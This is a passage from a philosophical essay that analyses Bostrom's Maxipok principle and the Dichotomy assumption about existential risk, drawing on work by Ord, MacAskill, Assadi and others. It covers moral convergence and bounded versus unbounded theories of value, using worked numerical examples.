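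Even a few futures in the gap between the clusters can weaken the case for Maxipok. Suppose that 98% of surviving futures would be worth 1 and the other 2% would be worth 0.5. With catastrophes included at zero, the distribution would look almost perfectly bimodal. But if one action could turn all the mediocre futures into excellent ones, it would be worth 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 given survival, about as much as raising the probability of survival by one percentage point. We therefore need to know whether the futures in the gap are the ones we can most easily change, as well as how many there are.

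Defenders of Maxipok can make a less precise claim, for instance that most lasting changes for the worse are themselves catastrophic. That may be enough for a rule of thumb, but the derivation above doesn't work for the exceptions.

### When some catastrophes are worse than others

The two-term formula values every catastrophe at zero. MacAskill and Assadi measure expected value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, so the zero is just the bottom of their scale, and it does no harm if all catastrophes are about equally bad. But on Bostrom's definition, human extinction and an eternity of torture are both existential catastrophes. To distinguish them, let L be the expected value of the future if a catastrophe occurs, with extinction at zero. The expected value of the future is then PK + (1 − P)L. Subtracting the baseline and regrouping as before gives an overall impact of

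(P_x − P_b)(K_b − L_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(L_x − L_b).

The middle term, trajectory impact, is unchanged. In existential impact, K_b − L_b replaces K_b, because avoiding a catastrophe puts a surviving future in place of a catastrophic one, and the gain is the difference between their values. The new last term is the value of making catastrophes less bad, multiplied by the chance that one still happens. If every L is zero, the formula reduces to the original.

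In the two-term formula, a future worth 0.08 counts as 0 if we call it a catastrophe and as 0.08 if we call it OK. Adding L corrects this by counting the future as 0.08 either way, so the threshold for an OK outcome affects only how we divide an action's impact among the three terms.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurs, there is a 90% chance that it is extinction, worth 0, and a 10% chance that it is a permanent hell, worth −10, so L_b is −1. If surviving futures are worth 1, a project that reduces both kinds of catastrophe in proportion to their probabilities gains 0.02 for each percentage point it takes off the total risk, twice as much as when L is zero. Hellish outcomes can therefore strengthen the case for reducing existential risk.

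The new term also lets us calculate how much Maxipok misses by treating all catastrophes alike. In the same example, a project that turned half of the possible hells into extinctions would raise L from −1 to −0.5. This would be worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as much as lowering the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points.

Maxipok can also recommend an action that lowers expected value. Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction and a technology that removes it. In 90% of the cases where humanity would have gone extinct, it instead gets a future worth 1, and in the other 10% it gets a permanent hell worth −10. The technology raises the probability of an OK outcome from 90% to 99%, so someone following Maxipok would use it. But if extinction is worth 0, expected value changes by 0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = −0.01. All the OK futures in this example are equally good, so the problem would remain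 even if nobody could improve them.

Dichotomy excludes these cases through the substantial assumption that no futures lie far below zero, or at least that none do with significant probability. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness almost certainly has no lower limit, since we can always imagine adding more awful things to an awful world.

One commenter on the EA Forum version of *Against Maxipok* doubts that the far future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The commenter makes an exception for suffering created deliberately to threaten altruists. The argument has some force against the idea that ordinary societies would gradually become that bad, but much less for animals or for prisoners whose captors will not let them die, and a regime of permanent torture would presumably keep its victims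 alive. Such futures could also matter even if they are unlikely. If such a future is worth −10, a 0.1% chance of it lowers expected value by as much as a 1% chance of losing a future worth 1.

### Ord's curve of value over time

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares survival and quality in a way that does not require outcomes to fall into two clusters. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If humanity lasts τ more years with an average value of v̄ per year, that total is v̄τ. He counts value equally whenever it occurs. He also assumes that we can assign value to particular times and add it up, which excludes some moral views, such as one on which an extra life matters less the more people will ever live.

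Ord then calculates what several idealized changes to the curve would be worth. In the table, v_now is the value of humanity per year today, v_end is its value per year at the end of its history, and g is a number slightly above 1.

| Change | What happens to the curve | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens t years sooner | About (v_end − v_now)t if humanity's end date stays fixed; about −v_now × t if the end comes sooner too |
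| Speed-up | History runs g times as fast | About (v_end − v̄)(1 − 1/g)τ if the end date stays fixed; −v̄(1 − 1/g)τ if the end comes sooner too |
| Gain | Every moment improves by a fixed amount a | aτ |
| Enhancement | Every moment becomes g times as good | (g − 1)v̄τ |
| Lower near-term existential risk | The chance of survival becomes g times as high | (g − 1)v̄τ in expectation |

Speeding up progress can be worthless or harmful if it also brings forward humanity's end. Suppose a dangerous technology would eventually destroy humanity, and faster progress only makes us invent it a year earlier. We would reach every later stage sooner but lose a year of life at today's level. Even if the end date is fixed, the benefit of an advancement does not grow with the length of the future. Ord therefore ranks safety above speed if humanity could have a long future, much as Bostrom does.

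An enhancement is a much stronger rival to risk reduction, because the same formula gives the value of both. In Ord's example, we reduce a 20% risk of catastrophe to 19%. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, which multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. Making every moment of a surviving future 1.25% better would be worth the same. MacAskill and Assadi's formula gives the same result. If surviving futures are worth 1, the lower risk has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1, and the enhancement has a trajectory impact of 0.8 × 0.0125, which is also 0.01.

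Ord, too, values catastrophes at zero. He defends this as an approximation by supposing that a catastrophe leaves a tenth of the future's value, which is about the most he would allow for an existential catastrophe. Reducing the risk would then be worth 10% less than his formula implies. This is a small error, but he considers only catastrophes that leave something of positive value. If a catastrophe led to a future so bad that it was worth −10, where the surviving future is worth 1, preventing it would be worth eleven times what the formula implies.

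Commenting on Ord's model, MacAskill raises a different objection, that the term "existential risk" blurs together two ways of improving the future: increasing its average value and increasing its duration. Extinction reduces the duration τ, while a permanent tyranny may leave τ unchanged but reduce the average value v̄. Someone who sees no value in creating additional happy people, but wants whoever does live to live well, has much more reason to prevent the tyranny than to prevent a painless extinction, though Maxipok counts the two equally.

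Ord still thinks risk reduction has an advantage. An improvement is a true enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. If we abolish an unjust law that our grandchildren would have abolished anyway, we help two generations but don't change the value of the distant future. Ord considers this a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements, and he thinks the most likely exceptions are improvements to values that are about to become locked in. Existential catastrophes meet the condition much more easily because they are, by definition, irreversible or nearly so.

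This gives Maxipok a possible defense that doesn't rely on Dichotomy. Surviving futures could range from 0.1 to 1, and K_x and K_b would still be almost equal if nothing we did now changed which of those futures we got. Someone who takes this view can accept that the dictator's world might turn out in many ways, but they need to show that our efforts to influence it would make no lasting difference.

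## Whether surviving societies converge on a near-best future

Efforts to shape surviving futures would also make little difference if nearly all of those futures ended up equally good. Bostrom raised this possibility in his reply to Beckstead, suggesting that many good enough civilizations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track," gradually approaching the best course open to them. MacAskill and Assadi interpret this to mean that any civilization above a certain threshold, for example one good enough to achieve 1% of possible value, will go on to achieve 90% of it.

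One argument for Dichotomy uses an analogy between the threshold and a planet's gravity. An object that comes close enough to the planet crashes or goes into orbit, one that stays far enough away escapes, and none stays suspended in between. The analogy supports Dichotomy only if three premises hold: societies that avoid catastrophe reach 1% of possible value, societies that reach 1% rise to 90% or more, and societies that never reach 1% drift towards zero. How long a society takes to improve hardly matters if its future is long enough.

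The rise from 1% to 90% is the hardest part to justify. A society at 1% still has almost everything left to get right, so something has to keep improving it.

In an extreme version of the argument, almost all surviving civilizations end up as the same kind of society, though not necessarily a good one. If cultural competition pushed every survivor towards a society worth 0.3, futures would cluster at 0 and 0.3, and nobody could improve a surviving future. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolutionary forces are this strong, since future people will probably understand them and could coordinate to resist them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse are less confident about coordination. They see a real risk that humanity will never choose its future, even if nearly everyone shares a moral view. If competition did determine the outcome, we would have no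 particular reason to expect a near-best one.

### Great futures and reliable decisions

A near-best future could be likely even if it is a very narrow target. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

A stronger version of the convergence argument starts from the same observation, that a great future requires people to make many decisions correctly, which they are extremely unlikely to do by chance. If a great future happens, it is almost certainly because people had a systematically good way of making decisions. Such a process would probably lead them to get nearly everything right, so great futures should all be about equally good. The people running it would also want their successors to decide at least as well, so the process would tend to last.

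Suppose the value of the future depends on twenty independent decisions, and each mistake halves it. On average, people who decided by tossing coins would achieve 0.3% of the best possible value, while people who were right 99% of the time would achieve 90%. But people who were right 90% of the time would achieve only 36%, which is neither near-best nor near-worthless. The argument therefore supports Dichotomy only if decision-making tends to become either very good or very bad. Its defenders can reply that people who are right 90% of the time would notice their errors and improve their methods. This is plausible unless they have already made those errors permanent.

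Someone who accepts this argument might sketch the possible futures as follows.

| Kind of future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No future to speak of, as after extinction | Substantial | About zero |
| Great | Substantial | Very high, and similar in every case |
| Fine or bad | Substantial | Small compared with a great future |
| Hellish | Small | Extremely negative |
| Partly great or partly hellish, mostly because groups divide up the reachable universe | Very small | A sizeable fraction of a great or hellish future |

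The table is only a rough guess. It is based on the assumptions that the value of a great future depends mainly on how many resources people can use well, and that this amount varies little because delays waste only a small fraction of the resources.

This distribution is close to Dichotomy, except that the hellish futures lie far below zero. Survival is also much less reassuring under it than Bostrom's remark suggests. In a "fine" future, humanity survives and people may live pleasantly, but the future has only a tiny part of the value it could have had. If people could never leave that state, it would be an existential catastrophe under a 10% threshold. Someone following Maxipok would then have to help establish good decision-making as well as prevent extinction.

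The argument works if we have no reason today to prefer one adequate process to another, even if those processes would lead to different moral views. Our choice among them would then not change the expected value of the future. But a process can be careful and stable without being adequate in this sense. A thoughtful dictatorship might reflect for thousands of years and still miss what is valuable, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could reason very well about how to do so. Each would try to keep later decision-makers loyal to its own aims.

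### Whether wealth makes people generous

Another argument for convergence relies on people becoming much richer rather than wiser. It assumes that a person's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goods. The function f is strictly concave, so each extra dollar of personal spending adds less satisfaction than the one before. The function g is roughly linear, so each extra dollar of moral spending adds about as much as the last. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

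Suppose that f(x) = 100 ln x and g(y) = 0.001y, with x and y in dollars per year. This person gains about 100/x in satisfaction from an extra dollar spent on herself, and always 0.001 from an extra dollar spent on moral goods. The two are equal when x is $100,000, so she spends her first $100,000 on herself and everything beyond that on moral goods.

| Yearly budget | Spending on herself | Share spent on moral goods |
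|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $1 million | $100,000 | 90% |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | 99.99% |

Even if her moral concern were a thousand times weaker, she would keep the first $100 million for herself but still spend 99.99% of a $1 trillion budget on moral goods. Forethought expects that after AI automates the economy, the people who decide how society goes could be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. Almost all resources would then go to moral ends unless many people had essentially no wish to promote the good, and defenders of the argument think such people are rare.

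This argument assumes that only moral wants are linear. Forethought gives examples of selfish wants that might be linear too. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people who collect cosmic resources the way others collect stamps. If the woman in the example also got 0.0011 from each dollar she spent on such a collection, she would never spend anything on moral goods, however rich she became, because someone with two linear wants spends every extra dollar on the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger.

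Competition for status can absorb unlimited wealth even when each person's desire is limited. Someone who wants to be richer than as many people as possible gains less and less from extra money as they overtake others, and nothing once they are the richest. But if several people want to be the richest, each has a reason to keep overtaking the others, so they may never have enough.

The giving of today's billionaires is weak evidence that great wealth alone does not make people spend mostly on others. According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. They could give far more without noticing any change in how they live. The evidence is weak because some of them may plan to give later, and because they are still much poorer than the people the argument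 is about.

Altruists might instead come to control most resources because they are more patient. People who care about future generations have more reason to save and invest, and perhaps to have more children. If altruists started with 0.1% of the world's wealth and their wealth grew 1% faster per year than everyone else's, they would own about 95% after a thousand years. But patient misers or fanatics would benefit from compound growth just as much. And if people make the most important decisions permanent within the next century, this growth would come far too late to influence them.

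Even people who spend almost everything on moral ends may be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of people who build endless temples to their favoured god. If the god doesn't exist and the temples have little other value, great wealth would let these people waste resources on a cosmic scale.

### Rulers and citizens who do not aim at the good

MacAskill and Assadi's clearest counterexample to convergence is an immortal dictator who rules the whole world. Since no rival can outcompete the dictator, evolutionary pressure cannot make this society near-best. The dictator would have to find out what is good and then choose to promote it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers of the essay's drafts thought even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future.

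But a dictator could learn what is good and not care. Moral beliefs might motivate people too strongly for that, but then a dictator who was happy with his present aims would have a reason to avoid learning what is good. He could forbid his advisers to raise moral arguments, much as someone today might avoid a lecture on giving to charity because they suspect it would persuade them.

The dictator example shows that a stable society need not converge on a near-best one, but it doesn't show how likely such a society is. It is also a weaker counterexample to Dichotomy than to convergence. If the dictator spends everything on monuments to himself, his world may be nearly worthless and belong in the low cluster. With the linear preferences described above, he would put every extra dollar into either the good or the monuments, so his world would again be either near-best or nearly worthless. Dichotomy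 fails if his moral and selfish wants both level off. He might then divide his resources evenly between them, and if value rose in proportion to the resources devoted to the good, his world would be worth about half as much as the best one.

People might also reach a near-best future without trying to promote the good. Humanity has become vastly richer over the past few centuries, even though most people pursued wealth only for themselves and those close to them. Forethought considers whether self-interest could produce moral value in the same way. This outcome is most plausible if total wellbeing is all that matters and people who have good experiences tend to recognize them as good. People who looked after themselves would then gradually discover the best experiences.

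Even on those assumptions, the best experiences might be available only to minds very different from ours. A bat cannot find out what it is like to be a human and remain a bat, so people seeking the best experiences for themselves might never produce the best possible experiences. They would also have little selfish reason to create more happy people, and they might have a selfish reason to create unhappy servants.

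### Agreement among people who want to do right

Moral motivation can reliably produce a near-best future only if most people with power reach the correct view and act on it. Forethought calls this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It also distinguishes two motives for doing good. Someone with a *de re* motive helps the poor, for example, because they care about the poor, and would continue even if they learned that something else mattered more. Someone with a *de dicto* motive wants to do whatever is best, and would change course if they learned that something else was better.

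Defenders of convergence can argue that people with *de dicto* motives would tend to agree. Since they would all be uncertain which moral theory is correct, they would have reason to share their evidence and arguments. Some theorems about rational agreement imply that this should bring their probabilities closer together. They would then want similar futures, which would support Dichotomy even if they were all somewhat mistaken. The argument doesn't apply to people with *de re* motives. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information need not settle their disagreement.

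The best-known theorems of this kind assume that people have the same prior probabilities. Suppose one person gives hedonism, the view that only the quality of experience matters, a 50% chance of being true, and another gives it 1%. They then hear an argument that both consider ten times as likely to come up if hedonism is true as if it is false. The first person's probability rises to 91% and the second's to 9%. Enough strong evidence would bring their probabilities close together, but it is unclear whether moral arguments can provide it, since people often disagree about how strong an argument is.

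It is also unclear how many people want to do whatever is best. Forethought asks readers to imagine buying their partner a birthday present while strongly suspecting that many years of ethical reflection would convince them to spend the money on someone else. Most people would buy the present anyway. Forethought thinks people today want more of the things they already like, including power, and do not generally act as if they were ignorant of important moral facts and eager to learn them.

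Wide agreement that health, wealth and freedom are good is weak evidence that people are close to sharing the same values, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists and those who think wellbeing consists in getting what you want agree that people should be healthy. With very advanced technology, though, hedonists might design minds that felt undifferentiated bliss and had hardly any desires to satisfy. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking: people who set off from the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

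Some of the present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such pressure can change what people sincerely believe, but it moves them towards the views of the powerful, which may or may not be correct.

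Past moral progress is better evidence for convergence. Many societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and become more democratic. But we judge this progress by values that the same history gave us, so unsurprisingly history seems to lead towards them. Forethought adds that liberal values may have spread because the societies that held them happened to win wars or industrialize first, or because they suit modern economies. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect further progress in a very different world.

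Many past reforms also depended on people who could protest against their mistreatment. Chickens cannot protest, and humans kill around 200 million of them every day. Future people might design digital minds that never complain, and people who might have existed cannot object that nobody created them. If a near-best future depends on treating such beings correctly, movements like those that ended earlier injustices may do little to achieve it.

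Advanced AI could remove some of these obstacles. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a good enough AI adviser could settle who is right about those. Such advisers could also find moral arguments no human would have thought of. But people might choose advisers the way politicians often do, for help in carrying out their existing views rather than questioning them. And an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection may not persuade them in an afternoon, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have struggled to see why online privacy mattered.

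### What moral realism adds

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If it is true, people who investigate ethics well might converge on the same moral facts even from very different starting points. Forethought therefore considers widespread, accurate and motivational convergence more likely if realism is true. But a moral truth independent of our wishes could also strike most people as strange or even alien, and they would then be less likely to want to follow it.

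Moral internalists think that a moral belief always motivates you to some degree, so if you believe stealing is wrong, you are at least somewhat less inclined to steal. Externalists think you could sincerely believe this and be no less inclined to steal. If externalism is correct, everyone could discover the moral truth and ignore it. If internalism is correct, people would be more likely to act on the truth once they knew it, but also more likely to avoid learning it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that decision-makers might even commit their resources to their present aims in a way they could not reverse if they later changed their minds.

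If there are no moral facts, what morality requires may be much closer to what people already want, but people want different things. On a simple form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. On a more sophisticated form, it is better for you if you would prefer it after ideal reflection. But if there is no objectively correct way to reflect, people must decide how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value simple theories and how far to move from their present views. Forethought sees no reason to expect people who make these choices differently to reach the same views.

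Even people who converged on classical utilitarianism, and so agreed to produce as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are happiest and which physical systems can have them. If the best use of resources is far better than any other, a small difference in their answers could make one person's near-best future almost worthless to another.

Many people think humans would agree with one another after enough reflection, but not with aliens or AIs. Forethought finds this intermediate position less plausible than either broad convergence among very different beings or almost none. If a near-best future is a very narrow target, the similarities between human minds are not enough to lead everyone to it. Something in the world would have to lead people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and this could lead aliens and AIs there too.

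Even if we are unsure whether societies tend to converge, someone could argue that we should plan mainly for the worlds where they do, because moral realism is probably false if they don't, and decisions about the distant future matter less if it is false. MacAskill and Assadi reply that realism could be true even if societies never converge, because people may ignore or avoid moral truths. It is also doubtful that less would be at stake if realism were false, since people who do not believe in moral facts can care just as much about whether others suffer.

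MacAskill's own estimates have moved slightly towards convergence. In *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments in Forethought's essay, then settled on 5–10% after studying them in more depth. If surviving societies reliably reached 90% of possible value, the expected value would be at least 90%. But a low expected value is compatible with Dichotomy. An expected value of 7% could mean that almost every surviving future is worth about 7% of the best, or that 7% of them are near-best and the rest are nearly worthless.

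## Whether value has an upper limit that is easy to reach

According to the easy eutopia view, a near-best future is fairly easy to reach once humanity survives. Such futures would be so common that most surviving societies would end up in one, even if people did not converge on the right values. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island, with convergence on the right values as good navigation. If eutopia is easy, the island is so large and close that even a badly steered ship will probably land on it.

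MacAskill and Assadi think the most plausible reason to hold this view is that total value has an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, futures of vastly different sizes could all come close to it. Outcomes would then fall into two clusters, a high one where humanity survives and a low one where it goes extinct, much as Dichotomy requires.

### Common-sense Utopia

The idea that value has an upper limit is intuitive. In the future that MacAskill and Assadi call Common-sense Utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to live almost as they like. They bargain instead of fighting, science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that better future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction.

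If this intuition is right, value has an upper limit, because no future can be more than a thousand times as good as Common-sense Utopia. But it doesn't imply that Common-sense Utopia is near-best. Someone who thought it was worth only 1% of the best attainable future would also refuse the gamble. Someone who thought it was near-best would have to refuse even an 89% chance of the best future with an 11% risk of extinction. Many people might refuse that too, but the choice is much less obvious.

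Even a limit of a thousand times the value of Common-sense Utopia is very low compared with what some moral views allow. Civilization could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense Utopia fits inside our solar system, so on such a view even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future would be far better than achieving it for certain.

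### Bounded total utilitarianism

Ordinary total utilitarians measure the value of a world by adding up everyone's wellbeing. MacAskill and Assadi describe a bounded version:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

Here v₁ is the first individual's wellbeing, v₂ the second's, and so on. The function f always increases but never exceeds some limit, so extra wellbeing always makes the world better, though eventually by very little. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises almost in proportion to its input at first and then levels off towards 1. In the table, a unit is some very large amount of wellbeing.

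| Total wellbeing | Value (tanh) | Most that a larger future could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 units | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 unit | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 units | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 5 units | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

If Common-sense Utopia contains 2 units, it is worth 0.96. A future with a trillion times as much wellbeing would be worth at most 0.04 more, so a guarantee of Common-sense Utopia is better than any gamble with less than a 96% chance of that larger future.

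The limit alone does not produce two clusters. A society that survived with 0.5 units would be worth 0.46, which is in the gap between them. Suppose we could reliably improve surviving futures, and the best project cut risk by one percentage point. By the earlier derivation, Maxipok would then be justified only if the values of surviving futures were within about 0.0001 of each other, so nearly all of those futures would need about 5 units or more.

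To reach the limit, a civilization would also need to produce the right kind of value. If hedonism is true, a future full of minds that feel only bliss could easily reach it. If wellbeing also requires things like knowledge and friendship, the same future might contain almost no wellbeing, however many minds it had. On a bounded view, a civilization can make up for using resources inefficiently by using more of them, but using more won't help if it produces nothing of value.

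MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, or 7% as much. People who think value works like this cannot assume that a rich, free society is near-best, because one serious flaw could ruin it.

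### Tiny chances of enormous value

A limit on value also helps with some old problems about gambling. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Suppose the player receives 2 units of wellbeing if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected payoff (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximized expected wellbeing would give up any finite amount to play, even though half of all games pay only 2 units. If value is the tanh of wellbeing, the game's expected value is about 0.98, and a guaranteed 2.4 units would be better.

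An upper limit on value also prevents fanaticism, the willingness to accept huge losses for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. If no outcome can be worth more than 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of something wonderful is worth at most a billionth.

But avoiding fanaticism in this way has a drawback, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates with a story about the devil. You are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade seems clearly worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any more life.

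Suppose n extra years of life are worth tanh(0.01n) to you. You would accept three trades, which would leave you with a 99.7% chance of a thousand years. You would refuse the fourth, whether the devil offered ten thousand years or any other finite number, because the extra years could not make up for losing another 0.1% of your chance.

Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude timid and the willingness to keep trading reckless. They show that we must be timid, be reckless, or deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. For people who maximize expected value, being timid about a good means thinking that its value has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas find both attitudes implausible for many kinds of goods, so avoiding fanaticism is an advantage of the bounded view but not a decisive one.

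### Where the limit would have to be

The limit has to be low enough for most surviving societies to approach it, but well above what humanity has already achieved. If past and present lives amounted to 2 units, the entire future could add no more than 0.04, and the case for strong longtermism based on the enormous value of survival would fail.

MacAskill and Assadi consider this a fairly narrow range, but it is quite wide if only human lives count. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite estimates that about 10^11 humans have ever lived. If Common-sense Utopia lasted a billion years and people lived for a century, it would contain 10^18 lives, ten million times as many. A limit could fall between those numbers, but it is hard to find a reason why it should, apart from the intuition that Common-sense Utopia is about as good as a future can get. If the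 limit applies to the whole universe, we also have to count animals and any aliens.

### Ancient lives and distant aliens

A moral view is separable if we can compare two options without considering anyone whose existence and wellbeing are the same under both. Bounded total utilitarianism is separable when we know what each option will lead to, because the option with more total wellbeing is always better. It is not separable when we choose between gambles.

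Another function with a limit of 1 is f(x) = x/(1 + x). Suppose we can either add 1 unit of wellbeing for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 3. If nobody else exists, the certain unit is better, with a value of 0.5 against an expected value of 0.375 for the gamble. If aliens elsewhere have 10 units, the gamble is slightly better, with an expected value of 0.919 against 0.917. Our choice would therefore depend on aliens whom we will never meet and cannot affect. It could also depend on how happy people were in ancient societies, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd.

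They add that the bounded view may also behave almost like a linear one. A curve is almost straight over a short distance, so if the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing, the value of anything we add may be almost proportional to its size. If value is x/(1 + x), where x is total wellbeing, adding 10 units is worth only 1.8 times as much as adding 1 when nobody else exists, but 9.9 times as much when there are already 1,000 units elsewhere. Common-sense Utopia would then be far worse than a larger future, and the bounded view would no longer support easy eutopia.

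Tarsney and Thomas prove that large background populations have a similar effect on several other moral views. One is average utilitarianism, on which a world's value is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create 10^17 future people with a wellbeing of 1.5. If nobody else ever lives, the first option is better, because it gives an average of 2 rather than 1.5. If there have also been 10^20 animals with an average wellbeing of 0, the second option raises the average millions of times as much as the first.

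Such numbers are realistic. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and that 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived over the past 500 million years. The whole universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life is common, nearly all of it is beyond our influence. These background populations make preventing extinction much more important for average utilitarians. But they don't support Dichotomy, because the size of a surviving population then also matters a great deal.

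Their theorems cover average utilitarianism and related views, however, not bounded total utilitarianism, for which the result depends on the bounding function. If that function is tanh and there are already many units of wellbeing elsewhere, adding 10 units is worth only about 1.2 times as much as adding 1, so the view becomes less linear. The background population's wellbeing also matters, not just its size. Tarsney and Thomas think the average wellbeing of wild animals is probably close to zero and may well be negative.

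Uncertainty about aliens weakens the objection further. With x/(1 + x), adding 1 unit is worth 0.5 if we are alone, but only about a millionth if 1,000 units already exist elsewhere. Someone who thought there was even a 1% chance that we are alone would base their decision almost entirely on that possibility, in which the limit still matters. The objection works best against people who are nearly certain that the universe is full of happy beings.

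### Limiting only the difference we make

Defenders of a limit could apply it only to the difference humanity makes, ignoring value in the rest of the universe. This would fit Dichotomy, which is also about that difference. But MacAskill and Moorhouse object that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

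For example, suppose a coin toss determines whether aliens have 0 or 10 units of wellbeing. We could do something that would add 11 units in the first case and destroy 10 in the second. The universe would then have an equal chance of ending up with 11 units or 0, rather than 10 or 0, which is plainly an improvement. But if gains count for at most 1 and losses count in full, we would be comparing a 50% chance of gaining at most 1 with a 50% chance of losing 10, so we would refuse to act.

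We would also have to decide how to combine good and bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish joint aggregation, in which we subtract suffering from happiness and then apply the limit, from separate aggregation, in which we apply a limit to each and then combine the results. They find separate aggregation more natural, although bounded total utilitarianism uses joint aggregation.

The choice between joint and separate aggregation can make a large difference. Suppose a civilization settles 10^22 star systems and makes all but one of them wonderful. The last contains as much suffering as Common-sense Utopia contains happiness. With joint aggregation and tanh, this future is worth almost 1. With separate aggregation, the happiness is worth almost 1 and the suffering −0.96, for a total of about 0.04. Forethought concludes that if we aggregate separately, using even one part in 10^22 of our resources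 for bad ends could prevent a future from achieving most of its potential value. A near-best future would then have to be almost entirely free of suffering, so it would not be easy to reach.

Joint aggregation avoids this problem but creates another. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of suffering, the future has the same value as extinction. Adding one Common-sense Utopia around a single star would raise the future's value to 0.96. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it strange that such a tiny change could turn a worthless future into a near-best one.

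### Common-sense Infernotopia

The most serious problem concerns futures worse than extinction. In what MacAskill and Assadi call Common-sense Infernotopia, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who suffer excruciating pain throughout very long lives. Suppose we can let this happen or use a technology that will either end civilization painlessly before the suffering begins or result in ten times as many sufferers.

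If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this at least fairly plausible. A wonderful society may not seem nearly ten times as good when it is ten times as large, but a hell seems to become many times worse as it grows. This supports their claim that there is no limit to how bad things can get.

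A lower limit on value would have repugnant consequences. If the world were already close to that limit, someone who used joint aggregation could accept a coin toss between adding any amount of suffering and adding enough happiness to outweigh the existing suffering. Someone who used separate aggregation could accept any amount of added suffering for a little more happiness. Beckstead and Thomas are also especially sceptical of lower limits, because each additional year of a bad life does not seem less bad than the one before.

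If value has an upper limit but no lower one, the futures in which humanity survives no longer form a single cluster at high value. Those with negative value could lie anywhere from just below zero to astronomically far below it.

Survival may then have negative expected value. Suppose Common-sense Utopia is worth about 1, close to the upper limit, and a hell that uses one star system is worth −1. About 10^22 star systems are accessible to us, so a hell that used them all would be worth −10^22. A one-in-10^22 chance of that hell would cancel out an almost certain utopia. If the chance were any higher, extinction would be better than survival in expectation, and promoting extinction could be among the best things to do, contrary to Maxipok.

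People who adopted an upper limit to avoid fanaticism would therefore face it again in a negative form, because what they should do would depend on tiny chances of vast suffering. They could ignore probabilities as small as one in 10^22, but if that is reasonable, they could also ignore tiny chances of enormous gains, and would have much less need for an upper limit. Ignoring such small probabilities also wouldn't solve the problem of smaller but more probable hells. A one-in-a-million chance of a hell that filled ten million star systems would have an expected value of −10, making it ten times as bad as a guaranteed utopia would be good.

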